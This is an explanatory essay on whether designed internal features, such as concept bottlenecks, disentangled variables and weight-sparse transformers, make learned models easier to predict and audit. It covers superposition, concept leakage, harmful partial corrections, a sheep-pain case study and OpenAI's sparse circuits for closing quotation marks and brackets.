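# Do designed internal features make learned models easier to predict and audit?

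## What designed features are and why they might help

Designed features are quantities inside a machine-learning model whose meaning or structure people choose before or during training. Most models have none. Developers pick the data and the training procedure, the procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers are good, and researchers work out afterwards, if at all, what those numbers stand for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey that later work in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand of how they do it. Designed features are an attempt to narrow this gap by building something readable into the model from the start, in the hope that people could then predict what the model will do on untried inputs and find its faults with less work.

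### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer is a row of units called neurons. The network receives a picture as a list of pixel values. In the simplest kind of network, each neuron in the first layer multiplies those values by its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and adds up the results. Its output, called its activation, is the total if that is positive and zero otherwise. The next layer does the same with the activations it receives, and the last layer produces the answer, such as a score for "cat".

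A feature is any quantity inside the model that varies with some property of the input. It can be the activation of a single neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found families of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges, each tuned to a different orientation. They understood these neurons well enough to set the weights of a replacement by hand, and the replacement behaved much like the original. A feature can also be a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted mix of several neurons' activations.

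Other neurons in the same network are harder to interpret. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues could find no property that the three share. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 relationships that nobody can examine separately. Polysemanticity seems to be worse in language models than in image models. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a count from a small language model in which the neurons examined fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each.

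One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

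Features placed at the corners of a pentagon interfere with one another. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours, which a threshold can filter out. But when two features at non-neighbouring corners are both present, the absent feature between them reads 0.62, while the two present features read only 0.19 each. The arrangement therefore works well only when features rarely occur together, as is true of most features in the real world. Few pictures contain both a cat's whiskers and a car's bonnet, for example, so a network loses little by letting them share a neuron.

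It is unsettled how far this explains real networks. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes an "incidental" kind of polysemanticity, in which unrelated features share neurons even though the network has enough neurons to keep them apart. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point to a more mundane source of overlap in language models. They took 407 words with several senses, such as "bank", and measured how much the firing neurons overlapped for the same word in two senses and for two words with the same sense. In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. Some neurons that seem to represent two concepts probably just detect a string of letters. When they adjusted for this in GPT-2, an early language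 model, they reclassified only about a tenth of the neurons that the standard score had flagged, though they regard that figure as a lower bound.

The dispute bears on the tradeoffs that designed features require. If crowding is the main cause, a model that gives each concept its own neuron has to grow or leave some concepts out. If neurons mix meanings for incidental reasons, a designer might be able to separate them with almost no such tradeoff. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as open questions both what causes polysemanticity and whether readable networks can be trained "at low performance cost".

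### Designed and discovered features

Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that researchers could either separate a network's mixed features after training or train the network so that they never mix. Discovered features are those that researchers identify in a model after ordinary training. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first network's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. The autoencoder only approximates the original activations, so a feature's label may describe the approximation better than the model. It also doesn't reliably separate mixed features. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18–36% of the active features in such autoencoders blended two senses of a word, and that quadrupling the number of features barely changed the share.

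Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, propose a test for designed features: the readable parts must be part of the model's computation, so that changing them changes the output. This test is too broad on its own, because a direction discovered in an ordinary network can also pass it. Researchers routinely push activations along such directions to change what a model does. Designed features differ from discovered ones in when their meaning or structure was introduced and whether it constrained training.

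Designers have tried three main ways of imposing it.

One way to design features is to name the concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, a first stage estimates a list of properties that people have chosen, such as "has a red wing", and a second stage computes the answer from those estimates alone. The properties get their meaning from human labels in the training data. A model confined to human concepts may have less capacity or need more labelling, which Gao and colleagues call an "alignment tax".

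Another is to cut connections. The developers of a weight-sparse model hold almost all of its weights at zero during training, so that each neuron receives input from only a few others. They hope that the circuit for a given behaviour, the small part of the network that carries it out, will then be small enough to trace by hand. This design fixes structure and leaves meaning open: somebody still has to find out what each neuron responds to. (Sparse connections are a different thing from the rarely active features of the pentagon example, which the literature also calls sparse.)

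The last approach is to give each factor its own variable, so that the model represents an object's shape in one place and its colour in another. Researchers call the result a disentangled representation. It is appealing because a person could change one factor without changing the others. Gao and colleagues consider the main difficulty to be enforcing this separation without heavy supervision or a loss of flexibility.

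### What a test score leaves open

Developers normally judge a model by its accuracy on held-out data, which are examples set aside from the same source as the training data. Such inputs are in-distribution. This accuracy may not show how well the model will do on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training data.

Suppose the task is to sort pictures into two classes, and every training picture shows either a red circle (class 1) or a blue square (class 2). One model learns to rely on colour and another on shape.

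| Picture | In the training data? | Answer of the model that uses colour | Answer of the model that uses shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | Yes, as class 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square | Yes, as class 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red square | No | 1 | 2 |
| Blue circle | No | 2 | 1 |

Held-out pictures from the same source fall only in the top two rows, so both models score 100%. Testing them on a million more red circles would not reveal a difference. The models give different answers on every picture in the bottom two rows.

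Scimeca, Oh and colleagues ran a version of this experiment in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021). They built training sets of simple drawn objects in which colour, shape, scale and orientation all matched the label. They trained three kinds of network ten times each from different starting weights, then tested them on mismatched combinations. All three kinds relied on colour far more than on any other cue. Two relied on it so completely that their accuracy on every other cue was 33.3%, which is chance with three classes. When the researchers removed colour from the matching cues, the networks relied mainly on scale. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that networks learn the simpler rule because far more of the weight settings that fit the training data correspond to it.

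An outsider can at least learn to expect a consistent preference like that. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found variation with no such regularity. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on the test but behave differently on other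 data.

Changing the data or the tests, while leaving the inside of the model alone, solves the problem in some cases. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports on language models trained on sequences in which particular tokens always played particular roles, then tested with the roles swapped. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules failed, but models trained with a larger vocabulary handled the swap, even when tokens and roles had been completely linked in training. However, someone has to know what two cues are to separate them deliberately. When Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiment on photographs of faces, with age, gender and ethnicity as the matched cues, none of the three fully accounted for the networks' perfect score on the matched faces. They concluded that the networks were probably using a further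 cue that nobody had labelled. Readable features might reveal such a cue before anyone thinks to test for it.

### The three premises

The argument that designed features make a model easier to predict needs three things to be true:

1. The feature means what its label says.
2. It keeps that meaning on new inputs.
3. The output depends on the features through a rule that a person can follow.

With all three in place, a person can predict the model's output in two steps. Suppose a model has a feature labelled "red" and a rule that gives class 1 whenever that feature is on. Someone looking at a picture of a red square can infer that the feature will be on, then apply the rule to get class 1, without running the model.

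A feature's label can be wrong. Because a circle detector and a red detector switch on and off together in the training pictures, a feature labelled "red" may actually track roundness. A person who trusts the label would then predict class 1 for the red square with complete confidence and be mistaken. The test score could not resolve this ambiguity, and it now affects the model's internal features. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel case from translation, in which a neuron makes the model choose a masculine word in Spanish. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, the data cannot show whether the neuron represents "doctor", which would be a bias, or "male", which would be harmless. A label can also be true but incomplete. In concept leakage, a concept's value carries information beyond what its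 name describes, and later stages of the model use that information.

A feature's label can be accurate on the training data but wrong on other data. Lee and colleagues cite a discovered feature for refusing requests. Researchers had identified it on chat-formatted text, but it failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Designed features can fail in the same way, because the part of the model that detects a named concept also learned from a limited set of examples. This failure is hard to catch because checks on familiar inputs don't reveal it.

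Even when all the features are labelled correctly, a reader may fail to predict the output from them for two reasons. First, the rule that combines the features may be too large to follow, as when a dense network with thousands of weights combines two hundred concepts. Second, the output may also depend on information outside the labelled features. Some designers add a side channel, an unlabelled path that lets information bypass the named concepts, because it recovers accuracy that the bottleneck loses. An explanation is more faithful the more closely it matches the computation the model performs. One way to check this is ablation, which means switching off part of the model or replacing its activation with an average, and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

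None of the designs guarantees all three premises by construction. A strict concept bottleneck with a simple second stage guarantees a rule that people can follow, but whether its labels are true and stable depends on the data. Sparse connections make the rule shorter, but researchers have to supply the labels afterwards. Separate variables are meant to keep their meanings in new combinations, such as a model's first red square, but whether they do has to be tested.

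### Predictability and auditability

Designed features might improve a model's predictability or its auditability, and each benefit needs its own evidence. Predictability is how accurately someone can say in advance what a model will output on untried inputs. The direct way to measure it is forward simulation, in which a person or another model predicts the output. Auditability is how reliably an inspector can find a model's faults and their causes with a given amount of access and effort.

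A model can be predictable and still hard to audit. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%, but different patterns of failure across winding roads and fog. For one of them, a simple curve based only on how winding the road is predicts quite well whether a drive will succeed, though not each steering movement. A passenger could use that curve to decide when to drive. But an engineer repairing the system would learn from it only that the system has trouble with bends, not which part of the network is responsible.

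A model can also be easier to debug than to predict. Lee and colleagues cite a concept bottleneck model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays as a debugging success. When it gives a wrong grade, a doctor can look through the estimated concepts, find the one it misread, correct it and see whether the grade changes. But the doctor may be unable to predict which concept the model will misread on a scan from an unfamiliar machine. Lee and colleagues likewise rate concept bottlenecks as producing claims that people can test and prove wrong, but not claims that predict new behaviour. This rating is a judgement in a position paper and is not based on their own measurements.

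## Routing decisions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model applies two functions in sequence. The first, g, is a network that turns an input x, such as a knee X-ray, into a short list of concept values, c = g(x). For the X-ray, these could include how narrow the joint space is and whether there is a bone spur. The second function, f, uses only that list to produce the answer, y = f(c), which in this example is a grade of arthritis.

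In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the older idea of estimating named concepts first and then basing the final prediction on them, and tested it on two tasks. Their knee X-ray models estimated ten clinical measurements and used them to assign a grade on a four-level scale, with a dataset of 36,369 X-rays. Their bird models estimated 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and used them to choose among 200 species, with a dataset of 11,788 photographs.

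Training aims to shrink a loss, a number that grows with the network's errors, and a concept bottleneck has two. The concept loss compares the estimated concepts with labels that people supplied, and the task loss compares the final answer with the correct one. Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways:

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels, and separately fits f to the task with the true concept labels as its input. The stages meet only when the finished model is in use.
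- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to the values that g produces, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- Joint training fits both stages at once by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. A small λ lets the task reshape the concepts, and as λ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary network.

The concept labels make these models easier to read than an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the bird images, then fitted linear probes, which are simple models that predict concepts from a network's activations. The probes got 9% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

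### Predicting the effect of a correction

Because f uses only the list, a person can overwrite one concept value and recompute the answer. Suppose an invented model grades knees from 0 to 3 with this rule:

score = 0.2 + 1.0 × narrowing + 1.0 × spur + 0.5 × calcification

For one X-ray, g estimates narrowing at 0.9, spur at 0.8 and calcification at 0.2. The score is 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 2.0. A doctor sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0. She can calculate beforehand that the score will fall by the spur's weight times the change, 1.0 × 0.8, to 1.2.

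Now suppose the grade also depends on a sign of disease that nobody labelled. Joint training can store that sign in the spur value, because values between 0 and 1 (soft values) have room for more than a yes or a no. Among knees that do have a spur, g might produce 0.6 when the disease is mild and 0.8 when it is worse. Both values round to "spur present", so a check of concept accuracy finds nothing wrong. The second stage learns to magnify the difference:

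score = −2.5 + 1.0 × narrowing + 5.0 × spur + 0.5 × calcification

The table shows two knees that both have a spur, a narrowing value of 0.5 and no calcification.

| Knee | True grade | Spur value from g | Score | Score after the doctor sets spur to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The doctor was right to confirm the spur, but doing so made both grades worse. She could still have used the rule's weights to compute the new grade of 3.0. Her mistake was to read 0.6 as the model's confidence that there was a spur, when it mostly encoded the grade. She also could not have predicted the original scores from the X-rays, since the three named concepts are the same in both.

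In Koh and colleagues' experiments, correcting the concepts usually helped. The correct values came from the dataset's labels instead of a person working with the model. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Without corrections, the independently trained model did slightly worse than the others. It did best once all ten concepts were correct, as one would expect, because its second stage had learned from true values. A joint model with λ at 0.01 got slightly worse when corrected, much like the invented model above.

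The second stage of the X-ray models was a small three-layer network. When Koh and colleagues replaced it with a linear rule that a doctor could follow and compute by hand, correcting the concepts helped less, and they could not explain why. They also call their bird results optimistic, because they gave every bird of a species the same attributes and assumed an expert who never misjudges an attribute.

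### What leaks, and how much

The spur value in the second model shows concept leakage. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found leakage in trained concept bottlenecks and attributed it to joint training, which rewards g for storing anything that helps with the task. They suggested training g without any information about the task.

That precaution was insufficient. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, used a set of handwritten digits with no fours or fives in it. They first trained one stage to estimate two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", then trained a second stage to tell odd digits from even ones using only those estimates. The true value of both concepts was always "no", so a second stage given the true values could do no better than guessing, which is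 50% accurate. Given the estimates, it was 69% accurate, because the first stage's confidence that a digit is a four varies with how much the digit resembles a four, and this resemblance carries information about which digit it is.

Leakage gets worse when the concept list omits something the task needs. In an artificial task, Mahinpei and colleagues defined three independent yes-or-no properties and made the answer "yes" whenever at least two of them held. They included only two of the properties as named concepts in the bottleneck. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. With the true values of the two named properties, the best possible AUC is 0.875, because the missing property decides the answer whenever the other two disagree. The jointly trained bottleneck reached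 0.999. To locate the extra information, the researchers tried to predict the missing property from the bottleneck's value for each named concept alone. The AUC was about 0.75, whereas it would have been 0.5 if each value had carried information only about its own concept.

Later work measures leakage in bits. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

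I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where c is the hard (yes-or-no) concept, ĉ is the soft value and H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer y. If knees A and B are equally common, knowing that a spur is present leaves one bit of uncertainty, grade 1 or grade 2. Knowing whether the value is 0.6 or 0.8 removes it, so the leakage is one bit. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leakage about the answer from leakage about other concepts, and suggests that a model may use the latter to correct its own errors. To detect leakage about the answer, it compares how much the learned value reveals about the answer with how much the true concept label reveals.

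These measures also suggest a change to training. An ordinary concept bottleneck has to make each concept recoverable from its value, but the value can contain other information too. The "Minimal" models in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also require the value to be predictable from the concept. If "spur present" is enough to predict the stored number, that number can't also encode the grade.

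Rounding every value to 0 or 1 is a simpler remedy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested it on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer. Soft values gave high accuracy, and rounding lowered it to about 0.5, as expected for irrelevant concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats rounded bottlenecks as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about their digits than they expected. The disagreement is partly about what "leakage" means. If it means the extra information in a soft value compared with the rounded one, rounding removes it, but a rounded value can still track something other than the concept it is named after.

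In some models, the concept names have little effect on accuracy. To avoid the cost of labelling, recent designs often take concept names from a language model and score each picture against them with a network trained to match images to text. Many of these designs make both stages linear. Multiplying by two weight matrices in turn is the same as multiplying by their product, so with enough concepts such a model can do whatever an ordinary linear classifier can, regardless of the names. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) got more than 85% accuracy on a 100-class image dataset using random strings of letters as concepts, and again using terms from Roman law. They add a non-linear step to the first stage so that the concept list affects accuracy. They also argue that researchers should routinely test their models with irrelevant concepts, which is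 an easy way to expose this fault.

### Side channels and concept embeddings

Since incomplete concept lists make leakage worse, some designers add a side channel. In a hybrid model, the second stage receives unlabelled values z along with the named concepts c, so that y = f(c, z). A concept embedding model instead represents each concept with a vector (a list of numbers). It computes two vectors per concept from the input, one for "present" and one for "absent", and blends them according to its estimated probability that the concept is present. Correcting a concept makes the model use only one of the two vectors, but that vector still contains details of the particular image.

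A concept embedding model can be much more accurate than a strict bottleneck. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) withheld three quarters of the bird attributes. In that test, the strict bottleneck identified 56% of the birds, an ordinary network 71% and the concept embedding model 74%.

A side channel mainly undermines the rule, because someone who knows every concept value and every weight still doesn't know what z will contribute. Koh and colleagues pointed out that it also makes corrections less effective, because the side channel may hold its own estimate of the concept a person has just changed. A side channel doesn't guarantee that the labels are true, either. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled value to the bottleneck in their three-property task, hoping it would capture the missing property. It did so only in some training runs,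 and the named values still leaked information.

Concept embeddings undermine the labels more directly, because "spur present" refers to a vector that differs from knee to knee. Gao and colleagues note that the second stage combines these vectors linearly, which keeps each concept's contribution separate. But if the spur vector adds 1.5 to the score, a reader can't tell how much of that came from the spur and how much from other information in the vector.

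### Unfamiliar inputs and partial corrections

Concept labels also have to keep their meaning when the inputs change. Koh and colleagues tested this by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared against the same kind of background, and for the test they changed which backgrounds went with which species. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the bottleneck models 48–50%. Koh and colleagues think the bottleneck models relied less on the background because many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training. About 7% of the concept estimates were wrong, compared with about 3% for models trained and tested on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues warn that the bottleneck models might have no advantage with a different concept list or a different change in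 the inputs.

Their bottleneck models had no side channels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested several designs that do let extra information through to the second stage, using pictures speckled with random black and white dots. A person could still recognize the concepts in these pictures and correct the model's predictions of them. In a strict bottleneck, correcting every concept replaces everything the second stage receives, so accuracy on speckled pictures rose to the same level as on clean ones. In the concept embedding model, accuracy stayed well below that level even after full correction, because the extra information in the vectors came from the speckled picture and kept distorting the answer, a problem the researchers call leakage poisoning.

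Their own design, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed vector plus an addition computed from the image. It multiplies the addition by 1 − H(p), where p is the estimated probability that the concept is present and H(p) is the uncertainty of that estimate in bits. The model therefore uses the whole addition when p is 0 or 1 and none of it when p is 0.5. This works because concept estimates tend to become less certain on unfamiliar inputs. When concept estimates were corrected on speckled pictures, MixCEM beat the concept embedding model by up to about 48%.

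MixCEM is more robust than the concept embedding model, but its accuracy still falls sharply on noisy images. With a quarter of the bird attributes and no corrections, both models identified about 74% of the birds in clean pictures. When 5% of the pixels were speckled, MixCEM identified 30% and the concept embedding model 24%. The design also doesn't work well when an image is so degraded that the expert can't read the concept either.

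Corrections can also make predictions worse on familiar inputs, especially when a person corrects only some of the concepts. With hundreds of concepts, nobody is likely to check them all. For example, if the first knee model overestimates narrowing by 0.3 and underestimates the spur by 0.3, the errors cancel and the score is right. Correcting only the narrowing then makes the score wrong by 0.3.

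Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define intervention harm as the average loss after a correction minus the average loss before it. They respond to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), which argues that leakage is harmless under two conditions. Sufficiency requires the model to retain any information in the input that is relevant to the answer but missing from the named concepts. Localisation requires the information about each named concept to be stored in that concept's own value. Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can satisfy localisation exactly, come arbitrarily close to sufficiency, and still lose any amount of accuracy when someone corrects a concept. Correcting a concept while the side channel stays fixed can give the second stage a combination of inputs it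 handles badly.

The proof uses a constructed case, so it rules out a guarantee but does not show how often real models fail. In experiments, Verghese and colleagues found more harm when the concept list was less complete. They tried a remedy from the earlier paper, training a model to do well after full correction. This reduced the harm from full corrections but did not reliably prevent harm from partial ones, so they added a penalty for any single correction that raises the loss. Together, the two methods substantially reduced harm from partial corrections and preserved accuracy.

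### Checking the concepts in a sheep-pain model

The system in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help* (Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán, 2026) shows the gap between using a concept and detecting it more clearly than most. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán wanted to grade pain from photographs of sheep, using a clinical scale that describes the state of the ears, eyes and nose. Their dataset had 334 images of sheep without pain, 126 of sheep in moderate pain and 24 in severe pain.

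Their first model attended to phrases from the scale but also kept a direct path from the picture to the answer. It produced tidy diagrams of which phrases it attended to and fluent explanations. But when they deleted phrases one at a time, each deletion changed the model's score by about 0.0001, on scores that ran from about 1 to 10, so the phrases had no real effect on the answer. Their next model therefore dropped the direct path and used a concept bottleneck, in which a linear rule computes the pain level from eight named states and nothing else.

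The bottleneck predicted the correct state for 80.1% of the ears, eyes and noses. Always predicting the most common state for each body part would have been more accurate, at 86.9%, but the results for individual states are more mixed.

| State | Examples | Share of that body part | Share of examples the model recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear flat | 762 | 87.0% | 97.5% |
| Ear rotated | 80 | 9.1% | 52.5% |
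| Ear flipped | 34 | 3.9% | 32.4% |
| Eye open | 629 | 85.8% | 97.5% |
| Eye partly closed | 104 | 14.2% | 58.7% |
| Nose shallow U | 296 | 89.2% | 24.3% |
| Nose shallow V | 35 | 10.5% | 37.1% |
| Nose extended V | 1 | 0.3% | 0% |

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán read this as a sensible trade in which the model gives up a little accuracy on common states to detect the rare ones that indicate pain. They recommend reporting recall for each concept (the last column) beside its base rate and number of examples, and summarising it as balanced recall, the average across concepts. The model's balanced recall is 0.563, compared with 0.429 for the constant guess.

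The recommendation is sound, but the table doesn't show the model trading overall accuracy for detection of rare states. For ears and eyes together, the model is right about 91% of the time, against 86% for the constant guess, and it also detects the rare states there. The whole shortfall in overall accuracy comes from the nose, where the model is right about 26% of the time and the constant guess 89%. Balanced recall alone would hide this too, because it averages the useful ear and eye concepts with a nose concept that mostly fails.

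The nose failure is also a case of leakage. In twelve test images that the researchers examined, the model labelled six of eleven noses "extended V", the most severe state on the scale, although all six were relaxed. The model predicted no pain for all six animals, and the label pushed it towards that answer. It had apparently learned to apply the name of a symptom to some visual cue that goes with pain-free sheep. A farmer who trusted the label would expect a high pain score when the model was giving a low one.

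Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán retrained the model without concept labels but kept the same eight concept names. Concept accuracy fell from 80.1% to 10.9%, while Cohen's kappa for the pain grades barely changed, from 0.524 to 0.528. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement with the true grades and 1 for perfect agreement. Checking the pain grades alone would not have revealed the drop in concept accuracy.

Another test removed a step in which the model mixed information between neighbouring body parts before estimating any concept. Because of this mixing, the value for an eye partly described the rest of the face. Removing the step raised concept accuracy to 91.1% but lowered kappa to 0.446. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán advise anyone who needs a separate explanation for each body part to remove it and accept weaker pain grading.

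## Training networks with few connections

The designers of the sheep-pain model named its concepts in advance, and the nose concept turned out not to match its name. Weight-sparse training restricts only the connections, and researchers label the neurons afterward. They can still get a label wrong, but they have much less to check when a neuron has only a handful of inputs.

In the best-known attempt, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI (a different group from Gao, Meng and colleagues, who proposed the test for designed features) trained small language models on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. In an ordinary network, superposition can produce interference weights, which link unrelated features. Leo Gao argues in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity,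 and weight sparsity* that forcing most weights to zero is a straightforward way to ensure there are none, though training such models takes a great deal of compute.

### How the training works

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and predicts the next one. OpenAI's sparse models are transformers, the design used in GPT-2 and most later language models. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token, and each place in the list is called a residual channel. Each layer in turn reads from these channels and adds its results back to them.

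Each layer is either an MLP layer or an attention layer. An MLP layer is a set of ordinary neurons that processes each token separately. An attention layer moves information between tokens, using several units called heads. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of every token so far, turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and uses them to take a weighted average of the values. A token whose key matches the query well therefore contributes most of the result.

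In an ordinary transformer, which researchers call dense, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from every channel. Gao and colleagues updated all the weights in the usual way, but after each update they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the others to zero. For example, if a matrix may keep two weights and an update leaves it with 0.9, −0.7, 0.4 and some smaller ones, the 0.9 and the −0.7 stay and the rest become zero. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes its absolute value larger than that of a kept weight.

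Training started with a dense network and steadily lowered the permitted share of nonzero weights over the first half of the run. Each neuron kept at least four nonzero weights, because neurons with fewer tended to stop responding to any input. At most a quarter of the activations at each point in the network could be nonzero.

One part of the model stayed dense. This table records how much each token raises or lowers the chance of every other token coming next. Its meaning is clear without analysis, and the sparse part doesn't have to memorise common pairs because the table already covers them.

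### Finding the circuit for a task

Even a very sparse network has too many connections to read at once, so Gao and colleagues took one behaviour at a time and looked for the part of the network that handles it. They wrote 20 small tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one task, it must close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds items to the two in different ways.

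They then pruned the model separately for each task. The unit of pruning is a node, which is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Pruning works as follows:

1. Every node gets a switch. A node that is on works normally, and a node that is off has its activation frozen at its average over the training text.
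2. An optimiser adjusts the switches to make the task loss plus a penalty for each node left on as small as possible. It leaves the model's weights alone.
3. The researchers take the smallest set of nodes that reaches a task loss of 0.15.

The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so a loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.86.

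Gao and colleagues tested whether sparse training made a difference by pruning a sparse model and a dense model that predicted ordinary code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were on average about one-sixteenth the size of the dense model's. Deleting a circuit but keeping the rest of the sparse model badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

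The comparison is fair in that the two models had similar ability and went through the same pruning. But it measures only circuit size, which Gao and colleagues themselves call a proxy for interpretability, and a small circuit can still be hard to understand.

Making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. However, the researchers struggled to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a challenge. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, cautions that the results do not guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

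### The circuit that closes quotation marks

Gao and colleagues studied three circuits from two models by hand, and chose them because they looked simple. Each circuit took a researcher about a day. The simplest closes strings and has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Suppose the code so far is `print('hello`. The opening bracket and quotation mark form one token, `('`, and the model should continue with `')`. If the string had opened with `("`, the model should continue with `")`.

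In the first MLP layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both types. The other indicates the type and is positive for double quotes and negative for single quotes. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Because the detector is active only at the opening quotation mark, nearly all of the head's attention goes there, whatever text follows it. The head copies the type to the last token, where a negative value raises the probability of `')` and a positive value raises that of `")`.

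The main components of this circuit are connected to the rest of the network by 41 edges, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could have found it just by following the connections, without knowing the task. They also checked whether its nodes meant the same thing across all the training text, and some did. One attention node was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, although the researchers say they picked it as a good example and other nodes were less clean.

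This circuit makes the computation easy to follow, but it doesn't make the model much easier to predict, because anyone who knows Python would already expect the model to close a string with the matching quotation mark. A better test is whether people can use a circuit to predict the model's mistakes.

### Predicting failures from the bracket circuit

Python lists begin and end with square brackets, and one list can contain others. After `[1, 2, 3`, a model should write `]`, but after a nested list such as `[[1, 2], [3, 4`, it should write `]]`. Gao and colleagues found that one of their models determined which to write in three steps.

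The token `[` activates a few residual channels that act as bracket detectors. An attention head then attends roughly equally to all the tokens so far, so its output is the average of the detectors' signal over those tokens. The model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. Finally, a second head applies a threshold. It attends mostly to a fixed default unless the depth signal is strong enough, in which case it raises the probability of `]]`.

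The averaging is the weak point, because nesting depth depends on how many brackets are still open, while an average also depends on how much other text there is. In an invented version of the rule, the signal is the number of open-bracket tokens divided by the number of tokens so far, and the model writes `]]` when the signal is above 0.07.

| Context | Open-bracket tokens | Tokens so far | Signal | Model writes | Correct answer |
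|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | `]]` | `]` |

The rule is right on the short lists and wrong in the last two rows. A reader could predict from these numbers that the error will begin at 29 tokens, where a nested list with two open brackets falls below the threshold.

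Gao and colleagues made the same two predictions about the real model, and both were correct. When they put a comment containing an unmatched bracket before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. When they made a nested list very long, the model closed it with only one. The long-list error appeared in both the complete model and the pruned circuit, and it varied with the strength of the depth signal.

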